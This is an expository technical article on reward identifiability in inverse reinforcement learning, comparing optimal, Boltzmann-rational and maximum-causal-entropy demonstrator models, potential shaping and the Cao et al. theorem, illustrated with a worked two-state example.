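# Reward identifiability under Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behavior models

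## Markov decision processes and four models of a demonstrator

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a numerical payoff for each step an agent takes, and searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would account for observed behavior. Biologists have used IRL to study animal behavior, and engineers use it for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate easily but struggle to write as a formula. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, where they infer the utility function of, for example, a worker or a traveler. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures.

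Inferring a reward from behavior requires an assumption about how the demonstrator, the agent under observation, turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioral model. Suppose a driver takes the longer of two roads on three days out of ten. An observer who assumes the driver always chooses the better road must conclude that the two are equally good to the driver, while one who assumes noisy choice can conclude that the driver prefers the shorter road and estimate by how much. Four behavioral models recur in the literature, and all use the same mathematical setting.

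### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition dynamics T(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The process is "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. In the simplest case, the state and action sets are finite, and the reward R(s,a) depends on the state and action. Some papers use a reward R(s,a,s') that also depends on the next state. Averaging it over the possible next states gives an R(s,a) with the same expected reward.

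A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and the return of the trajectory is its discounted total reward:

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

The value V(s) of a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual conduct in that state. V* and Q* denote the highest values that any policy can reach. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a long-run value into the reward of one step and the discounted value of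 what comes next:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V*(s'), with V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a).

Consider an MDP with two states, A and B. From either state the agent can choose "go to A" or "go to B", and both actions always succeed. The reward is 0 for each step that begins in A and 1 for each step that begins in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that stays in B forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V*(B) = 10. From A, the best action is to move to B immediately, so V*(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going to B has an action value of 9 in A and 10 in B, while going to A has an action value of 8.1 in A and 9.1 in B. The action value of going to B is therefore 0.9 higher in both states.

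### Rewards that behavior cannot tell apart

Ng and Russell gave IRL its first formal treatment in 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes an optimal demonstrator and characterizes the set of all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. This set is always large. It includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

Many rewards can fit the same behavior, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to describe which ones. A behavioral model is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Let T be a class of transformations that turn one reward into another. The policy determines the reward up to T if two rewards produce the same policy exactly when some transformation in T turns the first into the second.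 A demonstrator is more informative when T is smaller. Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on how the reward will be used. For example, someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can accept any reward with the right optimal policies.

The best-known transformation of this kind is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero for terminal states, if there are any) and replace the reward by

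R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step subtracts it after discounting. Over an infinite trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's choices do not affect its starting state. Every action value in a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the advantages do not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies of every MDP.

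### From optimal choice to noisy choice

Ng and Russell's optimal demonstrator puts probability only on actions with the highest Q*(s,a). Rawat and Rust point out that a single action generically attains the maximum, so an optimal policy is almost always deterministic. A deterministic policy can't account for the variation in real demonstrators' choices, and it shows which action is best but not by how much. In the two-state example, an optimal agent would always go to B whether the reward there were 0.01 or 1,000.

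Ramachandran and Amir introduced noise in 2007. They wanted the probability of an action to rise with its value, and in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they chose an exponential form for it, which gives the Boltzmann-rational policy:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(βQ*(s,a')).

A rule of this form, which exponentiates scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials, is called a softmax. Ramachandran and Amir interpret the inverse temperature β as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to pick good actions. As β grows, the policy approaches the optimal one, and at β = 0 it is uniform. The temperature is λ = 1/β, so a higher temperature makes the policy more random. Because the scores are ordinary optimal values, the demonstrator evaluates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, even though it errs at every step.

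### Randomness over whole trajectories

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) moved the randomness from single actions to entire trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of highway or number of left turns, then any model that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals, called feature expectations, also matches the demonstrator's expected reward. Many distributions over trajectories do this. The paper chooses the one with the most entropy, a measure of spread, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. In a deterministic environment, this distribution makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return, so two routes with equal returns are equally likely.

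The Boltzmann-rational model, a softmax over Q*, can give equally good trajectories different probabilities. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes connect two places, but routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch of road and split later. A Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good actions at the first fork, so route 3 gets probability 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. The trajectory-level model gives each route 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues also compared the two models on the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The most likely route under the trajectory-level model shared 78.79% of its distance with the route actually taken, against 77.30% for the softmax over Q*. The difference was statistically significant but modest, and it comes from a road network with deterministic transitions.

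Random transitions cause trouble. The 2008 paper extended the law to them by multiplying in the probabilities of the transitions:

P(trajectory) ∝ P(s₀) × Π T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × exp(return/λ),

where Π multiplies over the steps and the original has λ = 1. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation for environments where randomness has little effect on behavior. It remains in teaching use: the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives one form of the law for deterministic environments and another for stochastic ones.

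Suppose a demonstrator must choose between a sure payment of 1 and a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 2, so the expected payments are equal. With λ = 1, the sure payment has weight e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the toss has weight ½e⁰ + ½e² ≈ 4.19, so the formula gives the toss a probability of 0.61. It also assigns 88% of that probability to the payment of 2, as if the demonstrator could influence a fair coin. An observer who fits this law to a demonstrator with no taste for risk will misread the rewards. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the quantity the model maximizes, the entropy of a whole trajectory. This includes the entropy of the environment's own transitions, so actions with uncertain outcomes score higher. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra term "bonus entropy".

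### Maximum causal entropy and the soft Bellman equation

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed the bonus by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices. Causal entropy is the sum of the entropies of the agent's actions, each conditioned on what the agent has seen so far. It does not condition on future states, because the agent cannot know them in advance in a random environment. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), developed the principle further for control problems and games with several players.

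The resulting demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) policy, also called the soft-optimal policy. It maximizes expected return plus an entropy bonus of λ per unit:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The bonus makes some randomness worthwhile, and the agent takes its own future randomness into account when it values a state. Suppose it already knows the values Q_λ(s,a) of its actions in a state s. It then picks probabilities q(a) that maximize Σ_a q(a)Q_λ(s,a) − λ Σ_a q(a) log q(a). At the maximum, a little extra probability must be worth the same on every action, which means that Q_λ(s,a) − λ log q(a) is equal for all a. Hence q(a) is proportional to exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ). Substituting these probabilities back gives the value of the state, and together the steps form the soft Bellman equation and its policy:

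Q_λ(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V_λ(s')

V_λ(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp( (Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s)) / λ ).

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by the log-sum-exp in the second line. The log-sum-exp lies between the largest action value and that value plus λ log n, where n is the number of actions, so it approaches the maximum as λ goes to zero. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived the recursion for a finite number of steps. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, credit the discounted, infinite-horizon version to Bloem and Bambos in 2014. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the full argument that the equation has exactly one solution. If two candidate tables of action values differ by at most d, applying the right-hand side to both brings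 them within γd of each other. Repeated application therefore makes every starting guess converge to the same table, so each reward has one soft-optimal policy.

In the coin-toss example, both actions have a soft value of 1, so the MCE agent takes each with probability 1/2. In the example with three routes (no discounting, λ = 1), the shared road is worth log 2 more than route 3 because the later fork adds an entropy bonus. The agent therefore takes the shared road with probability 2/3, and each route again has probability 1/3, as under the 2008 law. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which works with a finite horizon and no discounting, notes that the MCE model and the 2008 model are identical when the dynamics are deterministic.

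Because an MCE agent values open options, it may give a suboptimal action a higher probability than the best one. For example, if the return of route 3 rises by 0.1, making it strictly the best route, the agent still sets off on the shared road with probability 0.64. A Boltzmann-rational agent, by contrast, always gives the best action the highest probability. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast, noting that soft-optimal policies may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

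Economists derive the same policy without assuming that the agent values randomness. In their model, each action carries a private bonus that changes from period to period. The agent sees the bonuses and always picks the best action, while the observer sees only the choice. Kang proves that if the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, the observed frequencies equal those of an MCE agent with λ = 1. No amount of state and action data can then distinguish the two models. According to Rawat and Rust, the private information reconciles deterministic optimal choice with data that look random.

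Terms and symbols for these models vary between papers. Ramachandran and Amir described their softmax over Q* as a "Boltzmann-type distribution". Herman and colleagues use "Boltzmann distribution" for the softmax over soft values, which is the MCE policy. Some authors apply "Boltzmann-rational" to both the MCE policy and the trajectory-level law. Skalse and colleagues reserve it for the softmax over Q*, which is clearer. The letter β is an inverse temperature for Skalse and colleagues but a discount factor for Kang and for Rawat and Rust. The 2010 paper by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey uses "softmax" to mean the log-sum-exp.

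### The two-state example, computed forward

Return to states A and B with γ = 0.9, and let the demonstrator be soft-optimal with λ = 1. The same two actions with the same consequences are available in both states, so the soft values differ only by the immediate reward:

V_λ(A) = 0 + log( exp(0.9V_λ(A)) + exp(0.9V_λ(B)) )

V_λ(B) = 1 + log( exp(0.9V_λ(A)) + exp(0.9V_λ(B)) ).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives V_λ(B) − V_λ(A) = 1. Putting V_λ(B) = V_λ(A) + 1 into the first line leaves 0.1V_λ(A) = log(1 + e^0.9) ≈ 1.241, so V_λ(A) ≈ 12.41 and V_λ(B) ≈ 13.41. Both exceed the ordinary optimal values of 9 and 10, since they include entropy bonuses. From either state, going to B has a soft action value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 higher than going to A, and the agent chooses B with probability

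e^0.9 / (1 + e^0.9) ≈ 0.711.

With the same reward, the demonstrator would choose B more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1 and about 52% of the time at λ = 10. The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so the scale of the reward cannot be determined when the temperature is unknown.

A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 also chooses B with probability 0.711, because its Q* values for the two actions also differ by 0.9. It matches the MCE policy here because A and B lead to identical futures, so the entropy bonus adds the same amount to both. The trajectory-level law agrees only on the first move. It discounts later rewards but not the randomness of later choices, so the probability of B falls to 0.692 on the second move and 0.675 on the third, and approaches 1/2 after that. The law's equality with the MCE policy in deterministic environments therefore depends on there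 being no discounting.

To see how potential shaping affects a noisy demonstrator, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. The shaped reward for moving from A to B is 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and for staying in B it is 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. Both moves that end in A have a shaped reward of 0. Shaping has turned a reward of 1 for being in B into a reward of 0.9 for choosing to go there. The soft-optimal agent chooses B with probability 0.711 under both rewards, but its behavior under the two can differ once the environment changes. If "go to B" began to leave the agent in A, an agent in A with the first reward would be indifferent between the actions, while one with the second would still prefer "go to B" because that reward is attached to the choice itself.

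### Known policies and estimated policies

An observer has to estimate a probability such as 0.711 from how often the demonstrator makes the corresponding choice. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) split the problem into two tasks: estimating the policy from observed actions, and working out which rewards produce a given policy. The first task is ordinary statistics. If the demonstrator visits each state repeatedly, the share of visits on which it takes each action converges to the true probability. Cao and colleagues can therefore treat the policy as known exactly and ask which rewards could produce it. Ng and Russell had already treated a fully known policy and a finite set of observed trajectories as separate cases.

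The two sources of uncertainty are worth separating because more data reduces only one of them. In the two-state example, the log odds of choosing B are 0.9. An observer can estimate this figure with a standard error of about 0.22 from 100 choices and about 0.022 from 10,000. The additional choices don't help the observer tell whether the 0.9 reflects a payoff for being in B or a payoff for choosing to go there.

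## The rewards consistent with a soft-optimal policy

A payoff for being in B and a payoff for choosing to go there both produce log odds of 0.9, as do many other rewards. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Cao and colleagues derived an exact description of all of them by solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward, given the policy. They assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition dynamics, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ, and is looking for a reward of the form R(s,a).

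### Solving for the reward

The MCE policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s).

The observer knows the left side. On the right, the soft Bellman equation allows us to replace Q_λ(s,a) by R(s,a) + γE[V_λ(s')], where E averages over the states that may follow action a in state s:

λ log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γE[V_λ(s')] − V_λ(s).

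Moving the two value terms to the other side leaves the reward alone:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V_λ(s) − γE[V_λ(s')].

An observer who knew the demonstrator's soft value function V_λ could therefore compute the reward exactly. But V_λ sums future rewards and entropy bonuses, so computing it requires the reward that the observer is looking for. Every function v, put in place of V_λ, yields a reward whose soft value function is v, so requiring the reward and the value function to be consistent does not identify the reward.

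### Every value function fits

Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state, and define

R_v(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Cao and colleagues proved that if π gives every action a positive probability and γ is below 1, then R_v has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function.

For the proof, let V be the soft value function that really belongs to R_v. The task is to show that V = v. By the soft Bellman equation,

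V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp( (R_v(s,a) + γE[V(s')]) / λ ).

Now insert the definition of R_v. The term λ log π(a|s) becomes a factor π(a|s) inside the sum. The term v(s) is the same for all actions, so it can move outside the logarithm:

V(s) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp( (γ/λ) E[V(s') − v(s')] ).

Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the gap between the two functions, measured in units of the temperature. The equation becomes

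exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γE[g(s')] ).

A gap of zero in every state solves this equation because the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1. Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to exclude any other solution. The exponential function curves upward, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials.

Let m be the smallest gap, attained at some state. At that state, by Jensen's inequality, the right side is at least the exponential of γ times an average of gaps over actions and next states. This average is at least m, so m ≥ γm. Since γ < 1, m cannot be negative.

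Let M be the largest gap, and consider a state where the gap is M. Jensen's inequality, applied this time to the next states, shows that exp(γE[g(s')]) is at most E[exp(γg(s'))], which is at most exp(γM). Hence M ≤ γM, so M cannot be positive. Since the smallest gap is at least zero and the largest is at most zero, every gap is zero and V = v. Substituting v into the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives π, which completes the proof. The argument needs discounting, because with γ = 1 the two inequalities would hold whatever the gaps were.

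The uniqueness result in Kang's lecture note gives a shorter argument. Since v solves the soft Bellman equation for R_v, it is the only solution by that result.

Conversely, the derivation above implies that any reward with soft-optimal policy π equals R_v, where v is the reward's soft value function. Different functions v give different rewards because each reward has only one soft value function. The set of rewards consistent with π therefore contains exactly one reward for each function on the states.

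The theorem requires only that π give every action positive probability. Every such policy is soft-optimal for some R(s,a), even if the demonstrator follows a rule unrelated to any goal. A single policy in a single environment therefore cannot refute the MCE model when the reward may depend freely on state and action, although it can when the reward may depend only on state. The probabilities must be positive because an action that the demonstrator never takes would need a reward of minus infinity.

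### How many numbers remain free

With n states and k actions, the reward table has nk unknown entries. The k action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so each state supplies k − 1 independent numbers and the whole policy supplies n(k − 1). This leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n entries free, which matches the n values of v. Cao and colleagues offer this count as intuition. The theorem is still needed to prove that the equations don't conflict or repeat one another, which counting alone can't rule out.

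The two-state example has four reward entries and two observed probabilities, which leaves two free numbers. In an environment with 100 states and five actions, the policy fixes 400 combinations of the 500 reward entries and leaves 100 undetermined. In general, with k actions per state, the policy leaves 1/k as many undetermined combinations as there are reward entries. The transition dynamics affect which combinations are undetermined, but not how many.

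One of the n degrees of freedom adds the same constant to every reward. If v equals c in every state, that constant is (1 − γ)c, and in a process that never ends it favors no policy over another. However, no single entry of the table is identified, because a suitable constant can move any entry to any value. The other n − 1 degrees of freedom change the rewards relative to each other.

### The log-policy reward

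The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). This log-policy reward always fits the policy, and computing it requires neither the transition dynamics nor the discount factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call it myopic in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In every state, the expected reward is −λ times the policy's entropy, so the entropy bonus cancels it. Future value is therefore zero from every state, so only the immediate reward matters, and a softmax over λ log π at temperature λ gives π.

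In the two-state example with λ = 1, the demonstrator goes to B with probability 0.711 and to A with probability 0.289 from either state. The log-policy reward is log 0.711 ≈ −0.341 for going to B and log 0.289 ≈ −1.241 for going to A, with no reward attached to the states. The table compares this reward with three others that produce the same policy. Its last four columns give the reward for each move.

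| Reward | v(A) | v(B) | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | 0 | 0 | −1.241 | −0.341 | −1.241 | −0.341 |
| 1 for being in B | 12.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 for choosing B | 12.41 | 12.41 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B is the worse place | 0 | −10 | −1.241 | 8.659 | −11.241 | −1.341 |

The second row is the reward that generated the behavior, and the third is its shaped version. The log-policy reward equals the third row minus the constant 1.241. In the last row, being in B is worth 10 less than being in A. A bonus of 8.659 for moving from A to B almost makes up for the loss, and a penalty of 11.241 discourages the agent from going back. An agent with this reward function chooses B exactly as often as one rewarded for being there.

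Even so, the log-policy reward is enough for comparing policies. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that it preserves the difference in expected return between any two policies. This is because replacing the true reward with the log-policy reward lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the soft value of the starting state.

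Suppose two fixed policies start in A, one that always goes to B and one that always goes to A. Under the true reward, the first earns 9 and the second earns 0. Under the log-policy reward, the first earns −0.341/0.1 = −3.41 and the second earns −1.241/0.1 = −12.41. Both returns are lower by V_λ(A) ≈ 12.41, so the difference between them is still 9.

Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the log-policy reward correctly predicts how the same agent would act with fewer available actions or at another temperature. An analyst could use it to predict what physicians would prescribe if one treatment became unavailable. The prediction is correct because switching from one consistent reward to another shifts all soft action values in a state by the same amount, whichever actions are available and whatever the temperature. If the temperature in the two-state example fell from 1 to 0.5, the probability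 of choosing B would rise to 0.858 under all four rewards in the table.

Both results hold only if the transition dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. If "go to B" instead left the agent in A, the two fixed policies would earn the same under the true reward but would still differ by 9 under the log-policy reward. To predict behavior in a changed environment, an observer needs another assumption to choose among the consistent rewards, such as a known reward for one reference action in each state.

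### Immediate reward and later value

The source of the ambiguity is easiest to see in a comparison of two actions, a and b, in the same state. Subtracting their equations removes v(s) and leaves

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = R(s,a) − R(s,b) + γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] ).

The observer gets the left side from the choice frequencies. The right side is the difference in immediate reward plus the difference in the value of what follows, and the observer sees only the total. A student who often picks the harder of two courses may enjoy hard material, or may dislike it but expect a better job afterwards.

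The second difference is zero in two cases. The first is when both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, as with two travel options that arrive at the same place at the same time. Then v contributes equally to both actions, so the policy identifies R(s,a) − R(s,b) exactly. The other case is γ = 0, when the agent ignores the future. The policy then identifies all reward differences within each state, but n numbers remain free because the demonstrator never chooses between a reward in one state and a reward in another.

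Observing soft-optimal policies for the same reward under two different transition dynamics or discount factors can determine the reward up to an additive constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for pairs of environments that differ enough that no two non-constant functions, one for each environment, change the reward in the same way.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

When a reward R(s,a,s') depends on the next state, the observer faces an additional ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. The rewards for different next states can change without affecting behavior, as long as their average for each state and action stays the same. For example, a bet on a fair coin that pays 0 or 2 has an average payoff of 1. A bet that pays −10 or 12 has the same average and would produce the same choices.

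Skalse and colleagues proved that an MCE policy determines R(s,a,s') up to successor redistribution and potential shaping. They proved the same result for a Boltzmann-rational policy, whose inversion uses ordinary optimal values instead of soft ones. The proof for the MCE policy starts from the fact that, under the softmax, two sets of soft action values give the same choice probabilities in a state exactly when they differ by a constant there. The remaining step is to find which changes to the reward shift the soft action values by a constant B(s) in each state.

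Successor redistribution leaves the soft action values unchanged, since the soft Bellman equation contains the reward only through its average over next states. Potential shaping with Φ lowers every soft action value in state s by Φ(s). We can check this by substituting the lowered values into the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward. The log-sum-exp falls by Φ(s') in each next state s', and after discounting this cancels the γΦ(s') that shaping adds. The lowered values therefore satisfy the equation, and since it has only one solution, they are the soft action values for the shaped reward.

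In the other direction, suppose that the soft action values of two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by B(s) in each state. Solving the soft Bellman equation for the average rewards gives

E[R₁(s,a,s')] = E[R₂(s,a,s') + B(s) − γB(s')].

Potential shaping with Φ = −B therefore turns R₂ into a reward with the same averages as R₁, and successor redistribution accounts for any remaining difference.

Allowing rewards to depend on the next state adds far more freedom than potential shaping does. The reward now has n²k unknown entries, but there are still only n(k − 1) observed numbers. For each of the nk state-action pairs, the data can restrict only an average over next states, which leaves n − 1 entries free. Adding the n degrees of freedom from shaping gives a total of n + nk(n − 1). In the two-state example, six of the eight entries are free. Four of these are rewards for transitions that cannot happen,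 such as choosing "go to B" and landing in A.

The extra freedom doesn't affect behavior until the dynamics change. With a fair coin, payments of 0 and 2, −10 and 12, or −494 and 496 all average 1. If the coin became biased and paid the larger amount with probability 0.6, they would average 1.2, 3.2 and 100 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, successor redistribution can produce any expected reward. This is possible because two different probability distributions impose two independent linear conditions on the rewards for the next states, and both can always be met together.

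This severe result depends on allowing the reward to vary with the next state. If the observer knows that the reward has the form R(s,a), successor redistribution disappears. But the observer needs a reason to assume this form. In the coin toss, the reward would have to be a payment for tossing the coin, whichever way it lands.

### Does potential shaping describe the whole set?

Cao and colleagues remark that shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards that lead to a given policy under fixed transition dynamics. This seems to conflict with their theorem. The rewards R_v and R_w lead to the same policy and differ by u(s) − γE[u(s')], where u = v − w. This difference is potential shaping with Φ = −u, averaged over the next state.

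The conflict disappears once the rewards and transformations are specified. The remark is correct for rewards of the form R(s,a,s'). It concerns the potentials of Ng, Harada and Russell, who used such rewards and wanted transformations that preserve optimal policies in every environment. When the dynamics are fixed, successor redistribution also preserves the policy, and potential shaping generally cannot reproduce it. For example, if the coin toss ends the process, Φ must be zero at both outcomes, so shaping changes both payments by the same amount and cannot turn 0 and 2 into −10 and 12.

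For rewards R(s,a), averaging over the next state has already removed successor redistribution, and averaged potential shaping describes the whole set of rewards consistent with a soft-optimal policy. Van der Laan and colleagues state that adding such a term preserves the policy and that every reward with the same policy differs by such a term.

Literal shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each transition. Skalse and colleagues point out that this can make a reward R(s,a) depend on the next state, so they allow fewer potentials when they restrict rewards to the form R(s,a). If an action may lead to either of two states, literal shaping keeps the reward in this form only when Φ is equal in both. Averaging the shaping term over next states removes this restriction and leaves the n free numbers of the original count.

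### States the demonstrator never reaches

So far the observer has known the policy in every state. An observer who sees only trajectories can learn it only in states the demonstrator can reach. A soft-optimal agent gives every action a positive probability, so over many trajectories it eventually visits every state reachable from a possible starting state. Cao and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other, in which case one long trajectory is enough.

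Without that assumption, the rewards for unreachable transitions are free, as Skalse and colleagues show. Suppose the two-state example had a third state C that the process never starts in and no action leads to. The observer would learn nothing about the two rewards in C, and changing them would not affect behavior in A or B. In general, if m of the n states are unreachable, the number of free entries in R(s,a) rises from n to n + m(k − 1). The extra free entries matter if the environment later changes so that an agent can enter those states, as when a new bridge gives drivers access to an island.

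### General state and action spaces

Many applications have continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles, where counting entries no longer makes sense. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to Borel spaces, a class broad enough to include finite sets, intervals and ordinary Euclidean space. They consider a finite number of steps without discounting, bounded rewards that may change from step to step, and a positive temperature, which they write as β. The n free numbers become free functions ψ_t of the state, one for each step t, with ψ equal to zero after the last step. Adding

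ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}(s')]

to the reward at each step leaves the distribution over trajectories unchanged.

This direction holds because, in expectation, the added terms cancel between consecutive steps and leave only the average of ψ₁ over the starting states. Every policy gains this same amount, so the optimal policy does not change. For the other direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two rewards that lead to the same distribution over trajectories. The log-policies for these rewards must agree wherever the demonstrator goes, and subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other shows that the rewards differ there by a term of this form. Equivalently, a change to the reward is permitted exactly when, treated as a reward itself, it gives no action an advantage over another along the trajectories that the demonstrator may follow.

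The phrase "wherever the demonstrator goes" excludes any set of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero, so the observer may also change the reward freely on such a set. In a finite environment, these pairs are only those in unreachable states, but in a continuous one they can include points inside the region where the demonstrator acts. If a driver chooses a steering angle from a continuous distribution, the probability of exactly 3 degrees is zero, so the reward at that angle could be anything.

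All soft-optimal policies in the same environment avoid the same sets, because each gives every action positive probability density. This part of the ambiguity therefore depends on the environment and the starting distribution, not on the demonstrator's reward. Requiring a continuous reward would rule out changes at isolated points but leave the reward undetermined in regions the demonstrator cannot reach.

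## Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators compared

A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy leaves n degrees of freedom in a reward table with nk entries. An optimal policy, the kind first studied in IRL, usually leaves all nk because it constrains the reward through inequalities rather than equations. An observer who applies the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models to the same behavior can still infer rewards that differ by more than shaping.

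### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

Ng and Russell considered a reward R(s) that depends only on the state and a demonstrator that takes one action, π(s), in each state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition under which this policy is optimal. The payoff R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison and only the value of the next state matters:

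E[V(s')|s,π(s)] ≥ E[V(s')|s,a] for every state s and action a.

The values are a linear function of the reward. If P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, then V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. With P_a for the transition matrix of an agent that always takes action a, the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

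In the two-state example, an optimal agent always goes to B. The inequalities for both states reduce to V(B) ≥ V(A), and V(B) − V(A) equals R(B) − R(A) because the two states offer the same future. Optimal behavior shows that B's reward is at least as high as A's, or strictly higher if the observer can rule out a tie. By contrast, if a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 goes to B with probability 0.711, a reward of this form must be exactly 1 higher in B.

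*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing one reward from the set with a linear program that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. In the two-state example, the separation is R(B) − R(A), which has no maximum, so the program needs a cap on the size of rewards. Unless the program also penalizes large rewards heavily, it assigns the cap to B and minus the cap to A, so the analyst's choice of cap determines the size of the inferred reward.

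When the reward may also depend on the action, the consistent rewards have an explicit form. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) it amounts to

R(s,a) = −D(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

where v is any function of the state. D(s,a) is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the others. The term −D is the advantage of the action, and the terms in v are potential shaping. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding result for a finite number of steps and adds that the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one if D is strictly positive on every unused action.

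The soft-optimal formula has the same shaping terms, with λ log π(a|s) in place of −D(s,a). An observer can measure λ log π(a|s), but knows only the sign of −D(s,a). If each state has one optimal action, the n(k − 1) unused actions each have a D of unknown size. Together with the n values of v, these give nk free numbers, as many as the table has entries.

The two-state example has four entries. Write r_AB for the reward for moving from A to B, and so on. Going to B is the only optimal action in both states exactly when

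0.1r_AB + 0.9r_BB > r_AA and 1.9r_BB > r_BA + 0.9r_AB.

These inequalities rule out some rewards, but the remaining set is still four-dimensional. A soft-optimal policy gives two equations instead, which restrict the reward to a plane. This example has only four deterministic policies, and in general there are kⁿ, so an optimal demonstrator with no ties can only narrow the reward to one of kⁿ regions.

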